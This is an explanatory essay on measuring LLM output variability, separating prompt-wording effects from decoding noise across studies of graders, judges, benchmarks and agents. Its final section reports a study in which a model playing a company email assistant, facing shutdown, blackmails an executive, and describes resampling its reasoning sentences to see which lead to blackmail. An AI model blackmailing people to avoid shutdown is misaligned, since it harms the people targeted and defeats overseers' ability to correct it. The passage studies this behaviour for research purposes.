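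Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains the method for researchers who use language models to grade learners' English. All the data are simulated, so the numbers illustrate the method and say nothing about any real model. In the example, 120 learners write to a professor to request an extension. Three models grade each request from 0 to 5 under four versions of the instructions, with five runs of each combination, for 7,200 ratings in all. The largest components are:

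| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between the learners' texts | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Models disagree about which texts are better | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Run-to-run variation and other residual error | 0.108 | 6.7% |
| Some models are harsher overall | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Texts, prompts and models interact | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Some prompts produce harsher grades overall | 0.053 | 3.3% |
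| Prompts change which texts rank higher | 0.052 | 3.2% |

Many studies check reliability by running one model with one prompt several times. In the simulation, this check gives a median agreement of .93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which most researchers would consider excellent. But the repeated runs all share the same prompt and model, so any quirks of that pairing count as agreement.

The generalizability coefficient treats those quirks as error. It is the variance between texts divided by that variance plus the error variance, which for ranking texts is:

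σ²(text × prompt)/n_q + σ²(text × model)/n_m + σ²(text × prompt × model)/(n_q n_m) + σ²(run)/(n_q n_m n_r)

The denominators are the numbers of prompts, models and runs. With one of each, the error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, and the coefficient is 1.089 / 1.475 = .74. Using five runs instead of one raises it only to .78. Four ratings from two prompts and two models, with one run of each pairing, raise it to .88. Differences in overall harshness don't affect the ranking, so this formula leaves them out. If the actual grades matter, these differences count as error too, and the coefficient for a single run falls to .67.

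Much of the drop from .93 to .74 comes from treating the choice of model as a source of error. That makes sense for a researcher who would accept any competent model as a grader. But in a study of one particular model, its way of ranking the texts is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Kishore allows for this by treating models as fixed, which counts their disagreement about the texts as signal instead of error. For one model, one prompt and one run, the coefficient is then 1.243 / 1.475, or .84. Five runs of the same prompt would raise it to about .90, and one run of each of four prompts would raise it to about .96, so varying the wording is still the better use of extra calls in this example.

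Four prompts are enough to improve an average but too few to measure the variation among prompts accurately. The 95% interval for the overall effect of prompts on harshness runs from 0.016 to 0.996, around an estimate of 0.053. Extra runs would not narrow this interval much, because it is wide due to the small number of prompts. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases.

### Measurements on real models

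*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to real evaluations. On the MMLU benchmark, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants. Terms involving the prompt together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and differences between questions about 80%. With a fixed budget, asking each question three times under one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design that added questions first and then prompts.

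These percentages describe the variance of an average over many questions, and an average can stay steady while individual answers change. Suppose a model gets the first of two questions right and the second wrong under one wording, and does the reverse under another. It scores 50% both times, but its answer to each question depends entirely on the wording. The effect of wording on a single question therefore includes the interaction between questions and prompts as well as the overall effect of prompts.

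Interactions between prompts and models can conceal an effect in the same way. Messing also analysed a safety benchmark in which three models judged whether responses were safe. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance on its own, but its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for 12.4%. A change of wording that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient largely disappears from the average over judges, but it still affects the results of an analyst who uses only one judge. The choice of judge accounted for the largest share of the variance, 43.8%, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%.

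Few studies vary the meaning of a request, its wording and the random draws together. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) did so in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, using estimation questions on subjects such as travel and personal finance. They changed the details of each question to create 12 requests, made ten paraphrases by translating prompts through several languages and back into English, and sampled each version 25 times. Five Llama and Gemma models produced nearly 1.8 million answers. Changes of meaning explained about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models and about 50% in the larger ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to paraphrasing.

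That last result is a reason for caution with percentages. The two smallest models gave very noisy answers, so every other source had a small share of the total. A noisy model can have a low percentage for wording even if its average answer shifts as much as another model's. Reporting the variances alongside the shares avoids this confusion. Kunievsky and Evans describe the remaining variance as a mixture of sampling randomness, model uncertainty and task ambiguity. For a fixed wording and policy, all of it is decoding noise in the sense used here. Uncertainty and ambiguity may explain why the policy spreads probability over many answers, but the sampler determines which answer appears.

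### When the prompts are not paraphrases

A large variance component for prompts is evidence of sensitivity to wording only if the prompts ask the same thing. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* sampled each of 12 models 100 times on each of ten prompts, all of which asked for uses of a plastic bottle. An automatic system scored the originality of the ideas.

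| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt × model | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats of one prompt on one model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Differences in prompting strategy, rather than paraphrasing, must account for most of the 36%. Besides a plain baseline, five of the prompts used different strategies, such as giving an example, warning against generic ideas or telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. These instructions call for more original answers, so a model that follows them should change its output. The other four prompts only changed the phrasing, added a format rule, reordered the information or introduced spelling mistakes, and their originality scores were similar to the baseline's.

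Even some of the minor changes weren't neutral. The format rule banned titles and colons, and models that followed it produced fewer ideas and more duplicates. An estimate for paraphrases alone would need a separate analysis of the baseline and the prompts equivalent to it.

The study's main strength is that it collects 100 answers in every cell, so sampling noise adds very little to the differences between prompts. Within a single model, the prompt and its interaction with the model together account for 82% of the variance in originality on average, but only 31% of the variance in the number of ideas. An analyst with one answer per prompt would therefore be much more likely to mistake noise for a prompt effect when counting ideas than when scoring their originality.

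Another large study shows that a variance component may reveal little about wording. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analysed 12,933 responses about 20 brands, in eight languages, from three AI providers and 15 prompts. The prompt accounted for 1.06% of the variance in sentiment scores and the language for 26.49%. These percentages do not establish that phrasing hardly matters or that translation matters a lot.

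The 15 prompts are different tasks, such as describing the brand or saying whether the model recommends it. The language figure depends almost entirely on English and drops to 5.07% without it. An automatic classifier scored 36% of the English answers as negative, compared with 0.7% of the others. English was also the only language in the study that appeared in the classifier's documented training data for sentiment. The data can't show whether the answers really differed in tone or the classifier treated English differently.

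The leftover 69% combines sampling noise with any effects specific to particular combinations of brand, language and provider, because twelve of the prompts were asked only once for each combination and the model includes no interactions. Żatuchin's corrected version of the paper rightly drops the original advice on how to divide a budget between prompts and repeats, partly because the repeated prompts were different questions.

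### Comparing answers in pairs

Comparing pairs of answers is another way to estimate the two parts. Two answers from Model X disagree 42% of the time, whether they come from the same wording or different ones. Two answers from Model Y disagree 8% of the time under the same wording and 53% of the time under different ones. The within-wording variance is half the disagreement rate for same-wording pairs, and the between-wording variance is half the increase in that rate from same-wording to different-wording pairs. This method requires no noise subtraction, because each comparison uses two separate draws.

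The same approach works for free text if similarity can be measured. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 30 open-ended requests, had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each, and collected 20 answers to every version from 42 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and measured how closely the embeddings pointed in the same direction, with identical texts scoring 1. Similarity averaged 0.821 among answers to the same original prompt and 0.781 between answers to an original and answers to its paraphrases. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models respond fairly consistently to paraphrased requests.

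These two averages give a rough split of the variance. If the embeddings have length one and the answers to each paraphrase are as similar to one another as the answers to the original prompt, the within-wording variance is 1 − 0.821 = 0.179. The between-wording variance is 0.821 − 0.781 = 0.040, or about 18% of the total. On average, most of the variation comes from repeated sampling, as in Model X, although some of the 42 models could behave like Model Y.

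The high similarity scores are harder to interpret. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to one prompt share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Answers to unrelated prompts, which Jiang and colleagues used as a reference, had a median of about 0.11. A drop of 0.04 looks trivial against a baseline of 0.11, but less so against one of about 0.7. The scores also don't show whether a paraphrase changed the answers' ideas or only their phrasing.

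Labelling the ideas directly would settle that. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for 750 answers to "Write a metaphor about time" from 15 models, and found that 80.5% compared time to a river. Of the answers the original researchers collected to "Write a metaphor involving time", 90.2% did. The prompts differ by one word, but the two groups of models had no members in common, so we can't attribute the gap to the wording. Measuring the effect of the wording would require repeated answers to both prompts from the same models.

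## Where variation across prompts blurs the separation

A wording effect recurs whenever someone uses that wording, so it is not decoding noise, but it may reveal nothing stable about what a model favours. Suppose a model recommends the train over the plane with a probability of 0.9 under one phrasing of a question and 0.3 under another. Both figures are reproducible facts about the policy. The right figure is 0.9 for a developer whose product always sends the first phrasing, but for a researcher asking whether the model prefers trains, the two figures conflict and the gap of 0.6 is measurement error.

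The same variation can therefore be structure for one claim and error for another:

| Claim | What to measure | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually picks the train when asked in these words | q(x) for that wording | Decoding noise |
| The model usually picks the train when asked this question | The average q̄, and how far q(x) strays from it | Decoding noise and wording effects |
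| The model prefers trains | Choices across wordings, formats and situations | Both of these, plus effects of the format and setting |

*Mind the Gap* (2026) ranks values such as privacy and security by a model's choices between them. It uses greedy decoding and concludes that its stable rankings "reflect genuine model propensities rather than artifacts of generation noise". Identical runs are evidence against generation noise, but they don't show that the rankings reflect a propensity, because a quirk of the wording would also recur in every run. Agreement across the study's five question templates would be better evidence of a propensity.

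Wording can even reverse the direction of an effect. Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*, had three models simulate the behaviour of 224 people who inject drugs, once as stably housed and once as homeless, at temperature zero. They then repeated the simulation with a paraphrased prompt. The difference between the housed and homeless versions of a person changed sign between the two prompts in 7% to 43% of cases, depending on the model. An epidemiologist who used only one version of the prompt would not have seen these reversals. Some of them may come from the variation that remains on servers at temperature zero, since the analysis didn't compare repeated runs of the same prompt.

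Some effects of prompt wording are quite regular. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that a prompt that leads the model to favour the first-listed of two names is likely to do the same for two cities. Random sampling would not produce that correlation, but it reflects how the model responds to the prompt and is not evidence that the model prefers one name or city to another.

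### Choosing the wordings

The choice of wordings, which Scherrer and colleagues leave to the analyst, can change the average substantially. If a model recommends the train with a probability of 0.8 under neutral phrasings and 0.4 under blunt ones, the average is 0.76 when neutral phrasings make up 90% of the set and 0.60 when they make up half. Collecting more answers makes either figure more precise but doesn't help the analyst choose between them. For a deployed assistant, logs of real requests could supply the weights, but a general claim about what the model prefers has no comparable source.

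*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* shows how much the choice of system prompt can matter. The study gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys and used their answers to place them on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map arranges countries along two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular-rational values. Each model answered under 30 system prompts, which combined three tones (standard, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11.

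On average, the friendly and combative tones both pushed models towards self-expression and secular-rational values, so averaging over tones doesn't cancel the shifts. A set with more combative prompts would give a different average position. The descriptions of the respondent raise a similar problem. Most are near-synonyms such as "an average person" and "a typical individual", but one describes a world citizen, and one of the survey questions is about national pride. A model that reports less pride as a world citizen may just be following its instructions.

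*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared the effect of paraphrasing a prompt with the effect of changing its context. Llama-3.3-70B chose between pairs of 15 countries on six traits, in five contexts that included a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. The researchers then paraphrased the instructions and reran the whole experiment, with 63,000 answers per version. Paraphrasing shifted the model's country preferences far less than changing the context did. The preferences therefore look fairly stable if the wording distribution contains only paraphrases, but unstable if it also contains different contexts. A Reddit post and a school essay have different readers and conventions, which is a good reason to count them as different tasks. But a claim that the model prefers one country in general requires the preference to hold across both paraphrases and contexts.

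Persona instructions blur the separation even more. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models judge one another's responses against a written list of values, called a constitution, and turned the judgements into a score for each model. One experiment combined five models with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in kindness scores and the model for the other 21%. Chang and colleagues take the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

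The 79% includes the effect of asking for different behaviour, such as empathy, so it does not measure sensitivity to wording alone. It also includes more than the average effect of each persona. The calculation takes the variance between the five models' average scores and attributes the rest to the persona. Suppose one model scores 0.4 as neutral and 0.1 as a Taoist, while another scores 0.1 and 0.4. Both models average 0.25, and so do both personas. All the variation comes from how particular models respond to particular personas, but this method would attribute 100% of it to the persona. The split also depends on the choice of personas. Chang and colleagues chose a range of positive ones, and adding a cruel one would probably have raised the persona's share.

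When the same researchers only reworded the constitution, scores changed little. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles by the philosopher Russell Kirk. Across the five versions, no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 Elo points, which corresponds to a change of about 10% in the underlying score. The comparison with the persona experiment is loose, because the judges saw the constitution and the models under evaluation did not. Rewording it could therefore change only how behaviour was assessed, while the persona experiment also changes the behaviour itself.

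Even among plain paraphrases, the source of the wording matters. *Brittlebench* used GPT-4o to rewrite benchmark questions and found that the rewrites did little harm to most models' accuracy. The models may cope well with rephrasing, but the study also raises the possibility that GPT-4o standardises the language and makes the questions easier. If so, machine-written paraphrases will understate how much answers vary across the ways people actually write.

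### When a paraphrase changes the question

Paraphrases reveal sensitivity to wording only if they mean the same thing, which can be tested in practice for factual questions. *Brittlebench* counts an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the edit removes no information needed to reach it.

The researchers checked this in two ways. For the edits most likely to damage a question, such as typos and split words, they used GPT-5 to compare 2,400 edited questions with the originals and found five failures. Splitting a phrase like "greater than" can break the logic of a question. Three annotators also labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. Annotators rated the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases to check that the annotators were using the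 whole scale.

This test can't be used for preferences, because "Which city do you prefer?" has no correct answer to hold constant. An analyst must instead judge directly whether two phrasings mean the same thing. The people who vet the paraphrases should not see the model's answers, because discarding any paraphrase that produces an unusual result would make almost any model look stable.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) acknowledge in *JudgeSense* that it is hard to check whether two prompts ask for the same judgment. They study models that judge other text, and give each judge the same item under two different instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". An automatic audit confirms that both instructions allow the same answers, neither asks the reverse question, both use the vocabulary of the same task, and they are not near-duplicates.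 The audit can't show that a given judge treats "factually correct" and "accurate" as synonyms, or applies the same threshold to both. In a model-based check, the checkers agreed unanimously that the pairs matched, but Bellibatlu and colleagues set this result aside as circular because the checkers had consulted the program that generated the pairs.

They had reason to be careful because one factuality template in an earlier version of the benchmark, which they withdrew, reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that understood both templates perfectly would have given opposite labels, and the benchmark would have counted this as sensitivity to wording. The mistake inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

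Researchers also disagree about how large an edit can be before it creates a new question. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) allows only typos, line breaks and synonyms. It argues that rewriting whole sentences or reordering a scoring guide would "effectively constitute a new measurement instrument". This strict rule makes it unlikely that a change of meaning will be mistaken for instability. But stability under the rule is weak evidence of stability in ordinary use, because people who ask the same question independently usually differ by more than a few synonyms.

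One way to separate the effects of meaning and wording is to vary each deliberately. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two things to deal with first in small emergencies. In one scene, a healthy cat jumps from a table towards a thick carpet just as a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. Five reviewers who had not seen any model's answers assessed each scene, and at least four had to agree that the object faced the greater damage. Across 285 such prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31% of its answers. Ten matched scenes reversed the facts, for example by having the cat fall from a high balcony and the cup fall towards a padded box. In these, the model put the person or animal first every time. Such a change is a response to the facts, so counting it as inconsistency would be a mistake.

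Li and colleagues ran a similar control on the models' written reasoning. When they neutralised general rules such as "human safety takes priority", three Qwen models chose the living subject about 10 to 15 percentage points less often. Paraphrasing the passages without changing their meaning did not lower the rate, so the content of the rules must have mattered, not just the act of editing.

### Designs that mix wording with sampling

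Even with perfect paraphrases, a study may be unable to tell wording effects from random draws. *Brittlebench*, a large example, applies typos, padding, added instructions and paraphrases to standard benchmarks, and splits the variance in correctness between question difficulty and prompt changes. Prompt changes account for roughly half the variance for most of its open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

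However, each version of a question was run only once, so the prompt share also includes any variation between runs. Suppose wording has no effect, and a model always answers half the questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the others. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from differences between questions. With one run for each of many wordings, the method would wrongly attribute the other 0.125, or 67% of the total, to the prompts.

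The upper bound could still be close to the true value if decoding was nearly deterministic, as the researchers assume. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Running each prompt a second time would have shown how much the outputs still varied between runs.

The share also covers much more than rewording:

| Largest average drop in accuracy, in percentage points | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Padding with extra characters | Paraphrases |
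|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The padding that hurt Llama 3.1 8B most was a row of quotation marks before and after the text. This is a real weakness, but it is little evidence of whether the model gives the same answer to two sensible phrasings. The small drops for paraphrases don't show this either, because they are averages, and the answers to individual questions may still have changed.

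*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* does measure sampling separately, but the two layers still overlap. For each model and question, it calculates a noise-to-signal ratio:

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of answers to one prompt over ten seeds, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 system prompts, and σ_culture is the spread of the models' average answers. The ratio exceeds 1 for 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs (42%). For those pairs, the combined noise is larger than the between-model differences that a cultural interpretation relies on.

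Anthropic's interface has no seed option, so the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 deterministically, which made σ_seed zero on every question. They rightly treat the model's ratios as lower bounds. They could have measured sampling variation without a seed by sending ten ordinary requests at the default temperature, because each would have used fresh random draws.

The description of the prompt experiment is also inconsistent. According to one passage, every model ran at temperature zero while the prompts varied, but according to another, the commercial models ran at their default temperatures at every stage. If the second is correct, σ_prompt includes sampling noise as well as σ_seed, so adding them counts that noise twice. For a model whose answers vary by one point through sampling alone, both terms would be about 1, for a total of 2. If the spread between models were 1.5, the ratio would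 be 1.33 instead of 0.67, and the pair would wrongly fail the test. Even without double counting, adding two standard deviations overstates the combined variation when the sources are independent, though the researchers chose the sum as a conservative upper bound.

The ratio also depends on how the survey question is phrased. The researchers first asked about "the role of God", partly because one model, AceGPT-7B, refused to answer the survey's original wording, "How important is God". The median ratio across models was 1.45 with the new wording and 0.95 with the original, so the choice of wording moved the median across the threshold.

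Repeating each wording avoids most of this trouble. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each item to a judge four times, twice under each of two instructions. They then measured how much less often the judge's answers matched across the two wordings than on identical prompts. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when the task was to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and by 6 points when it was to say whether a statement was factual. The drops were smaller on two tasks that involved choosing between texts. After the researchers accounted for how models from the same company tend to behave alike, only the first two drops were clearly above the 2-point threshold they had set for practical importance.

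Some algebra shows what such a subtraction measures. If a judge says yes with probability q₁ under one wording and q₂ under the other, and the repeats of both wordings are averaged, the expected loss of agreement is:

(q₁ − q₂)²

For the train question, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, agreement averages 0.70 within a wording and 0.34 between wordings. The drop of 0.36 is the square of the 0.6 difference between the two probabilities. Squaring makes moderate effects look small, since a shift of 20 percentage points lowers agreement by only 4 points. It also means that agreement can drop by at most 0.25 for a judge at 0.5 under the first wording, whereas it can drop from 1 to 0 for a judge at 0 or 1.

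A judge with noisy verdicts can therefore appear stable when prompts are reworded. On the coherence task, llama3-8b's verdicts matched every time on identical prompts and 67% of the time across wordings. Agreement fell much less for deepseek-v4-flash, from 67% to 62%, but its verdicts were no more consistent across wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions about a judge on any task where its verdicts on identical prompts match less than 90% of the time. They adopted this rule after a faulty setting in a pilot made a judge so noisy that the wording effect disappeared.

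Majority votes only partly solve the problem. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of responses to ten questions, with two equivalent instructions and 20 trials of each. The majority verdict was the same under both instructions on eight questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven for GPT-4.1-mini. Chance could account for a good deal of the disagreements. If a judge splits 60/40 on a question under both instructions, two sets of 20 trials will produce opposite majorities about a quarter of the time, leaving ties aside. Comparing vote shares would be more informative than comparing majorities.

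*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) provides a clearer case at the level of averages. One judge's overall score changed by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperatures, but by more than 5 points when its instruction format changed. The size of the format effect changed with a different judge and a different model under evaluation, and on hard queries its direction could change too. The researchers withdrew their suggestion that format is always a dominant factor.

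### When the scoring creates the instability

Scoring errors can look like effects of prompt wording, as with the classifier that misreads vague answers. If a model writes "B" under one wording and "the second option" under another, a rigid scoring program may accept only "B", although the choice is the same.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises in this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method scores the answer options by their log-probabilities, without using the model's written answer. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared the written answers with the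 correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The remedy can also work without a language model. On a mathematics benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, which gave rankings about as consistent as the model judge's.

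Their evidence about rigid scoring is convincing, but it doesn't show that wording has almost no effect. In a check with human annotators, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 73% of questions overall, and on 52% of those in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. So at least one template changed whether the answer was correct on about a quarter of all the questions and nearly half of the GPQA-Diamond ones. Each template may still change the result only rarely. If each independently had a 2.6% chance of departing from a question's usual result, 73% of questions would still be unanimous. Some of the changes may also reflect near ties, since all the answers came from greedy decoding.

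*JudgeSense* partly responds to this argument. If a language model does the scoring, its sensitivity to wording becomes part of the measurement. Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed only a few fixed labels, such as yes and no, so a scorer's failure to recognise an unusual phrasing can't easily explain their results. The two studies are compatible, because Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer and asked whether a response matched it, which is simpler than rating coherence. Scoring a preference is harder in a different way, because there is no correct answer to compare against and the judge must decide which option a vague reply favours.

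In the cultural-values study, GPT-4o had a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.14, while GPT-4o-mini, tested in the same way, had a median of zero. The researchers suggest this may be a scoring artefact, because GPT-4o may hedge or reword its numerical answers more often, causing their parsing program to record different values for the same opinion. They have no direct evidence for this, but reading a sample of the raw answers would be a simple way to test it.

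Sometimes the output is faulty but the decision behind it is not. When *Brittlebench* split words in programming tasks by inserting spaces, models copied the broken words into their code as variable names. The code followed the intended logic but didn't run. This is a real failure for a programmer, but very weak evidence that the model misunderstood the task.

### Steady decisions and moving details

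In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured decisions and format separately. Eight small open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories and had to return the result in JSON. Each model ran four versions of the instructions three times each.

| Share of answers containing valid JSON | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
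|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95% | 15% | 28% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 98% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% |

The collapse is too large and consistent to be sampling noise, but the labels hardly changed. For the Llama and Qwen models, the original and paraphrased prompts often produced the same label more than 90% of the time, as long as the scorer could find a label in a malformed answer. With a scorer that accepted only valid JSON, wording would have appeared to have a huge effect on classification. One model, Olmo-3-7B, was unstable in both its labels and its format, so stable labels can't be assumed for every model.

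Choices about values and risk can also be steady. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of each prompt. Results from a questionnaire about values varied by 9.3% of their mean across versions, compared with 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. The comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different kinds of score, but it suggests that phrasing affects how models describe their values more than how they act on them. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) tested 29 models on four evaluations, with three versions of its prompts and up to three levels of reasoning. Its main results held across the prompts and became stronger with more reasoning. But these results are patterns across many models, so they could hold even if a few models changed their answers.

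In other cases a preference persists across prompts but its strength varies. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used choices between hotel rooms to estimate how much a model would pay for features such as a view or access to a club lounge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were similar enough across paraphrases that an analyst could reasonably quote a price, while GPT-4o's were more spread out. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimates for a view, club access and a smartphone ranged so widely that some were negative, which would mean paying to avoid the feature. Even the sign of Llama's estimate for a view depended on the paraphrase.

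## Long reasoning and agent runs

Even with a fixed prompt, a long output gives small random differences many chances to change the result. This is easiest to see in agents, which are models that call tools and read the results in a loop. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the same repair to Django, a web framework, at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

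Two texts that differ at one token tend to diverge further, as earlier examples showed. In an agent, the text also determines which commands run, and their results feed back into the model's input. For one coding model, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 under normal sampling and at token 56 at temperature zero, both within about the first 1% of the run.

The Django example doesn't prove that the change of phrase decided the outcome. The two runs also differed in everything afterwards, and perhaps either phrase would lead to success about half the time. To find out, an analyst would sample many continuations from each phrase at token 94 and compare the success rates.

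### Regenerating from a fixed point

This method is called resampling from a point. The analyst keeps the first i sentences of an output, generates the rest many times with fresh random draws, and counts how often the behaviour appears. The count estimates:

qᵢ = P(behaviour | x, s₁, s₂, …, sᵢ)

Here x is the prompt and s₁ to sᵢ are the sentences kept. With no sentences kept, the probability is q(x), the ordinary probability of the behaviour. At the end of the output it is 0 or 1, because the behaviour has either happened or not. Repeating the procedure at every sentence shows where the probability changed.

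Averaged over everything the model might write next, qᵢ equals qᵢ₋₁. Suppose the probability of blackmail is 0.40 at some point. A quarter of the time, the model's next sentence is a threatening plan that raises the probability to 0.85. Otherwise, the next sentence lowers it to 0.25. The average is still 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.40.

In the same example, the outcome has a probability of 0.40 and so a variance of 0.24. The average squared change in that probability from the choice of this one sentence is 0.25 × 0.45² + 0.75 × 0.15² = 0.0675. The choice therefore accounts for 28% of the remaining decoding noise, and later draws account for the other 72%.

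The rule holds only across all the outputs a model might produce. If an analyst studies only outputs that ended in blackmail, the probability of blackmail must climb from q(x) to 1 in every one of them. Some sentences will then appear to push the model towards blackmail only because of how the analyst chose the outputs.

Resampling also gives noisy estimates and takes a lot of compute. With 100 continuations from each position, the standard error is 5 percentage points for a probability near 50%, and about 7 for the difference between neighbouring positions. A rise from 40% to 50% after one sentence could easily be chance. Even at this sample size, a transcript of 100 sentences requires 10,000 continuations.

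### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to individual tokens. For each question, they first generated one answer from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by greedy decoding. At each position in that answer, they took up to ten of the most likely tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. This took about a million tokens per answer, so they tested only a few dozen questions from each of seven tasks.

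In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. After that, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. The model's estimated confidence would be about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so measuring it only at the end would hide its earlier uncertainty.

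Unsurprisingly, writing down a name settles an answer about that name, but other forks were harder to predict. In a mathematics problem, the final answer depended on whether the model next wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

Bigelow and colleagues used two tests to see how common forks are. The first looks for abrupt changes in the answer probabilities along the greedy text. It found at least one such change in 63% of problems about joining the last letters of names and 43% of general-knowledge questions, but found none in the coin-flip puzzles.

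The second test considers the tokens that the greedy text passed over. At each position, the hazard h is the total probability of alternatives that would shift the answer probabilities substantially, by about 42 percentage points if there are two answers. The chance of getting through a text without drawing such an alternative is:

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

Small hazards add up over a long text. If each of 500 tokens had a hazard of only 0.2%, the chance of avoiding them all would be 37%. The measured averages were lower still, from 13% to 33% depending on the task. (The paper prints the formula as one minus the product of the hazards, which would rise with length, but its plotted curves fall.)

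The coin-flip puzzles had no abrupt changes, but their survival rate was only 20%. These results are compatible because a greedily decoded text can proceed steadily to its answer even when many of the alternative tokens would have led to different answers.

These figures may be exaggerated. With only 30 continuations per token and hundreds of comparisons per text, a few large differences will arise by chance. Bigelow and colleagues also weight each continuation by its probability. Sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so unless they counted each distinct continuation only once, the weighting favours likely ones twice and makes the answer probabilities look more lopsided than they are.

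Models may decide what to say as they go. A model that writes "hole" instead of "hotel" might continue with a story about a hole, while a person would usually correct the slip. Newer models that reason before answering can go back and correct themselves, so the rates for GPT-3.5 may not apply to them.

### Which sentences lead to blackmail

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences to test whether the reasons a model writes down affect what it does. They used a scenario from earlier Anthropic research in which the model plays Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex learns from its inbox that the chief technology officer is about to wipe the system and is having an affair.

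The researchers tested four open-weight reasoning models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family, one from Nvidia and one from DeepSeek. For each model they collected 20 reasoning transcripts that ended in blackmail, then generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the outcomes when the sentence stays with the outcomes when the model writes something different in its place. A replacement counts as different if its similarity in meaning to the original is below the median. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of outcome probabilities:

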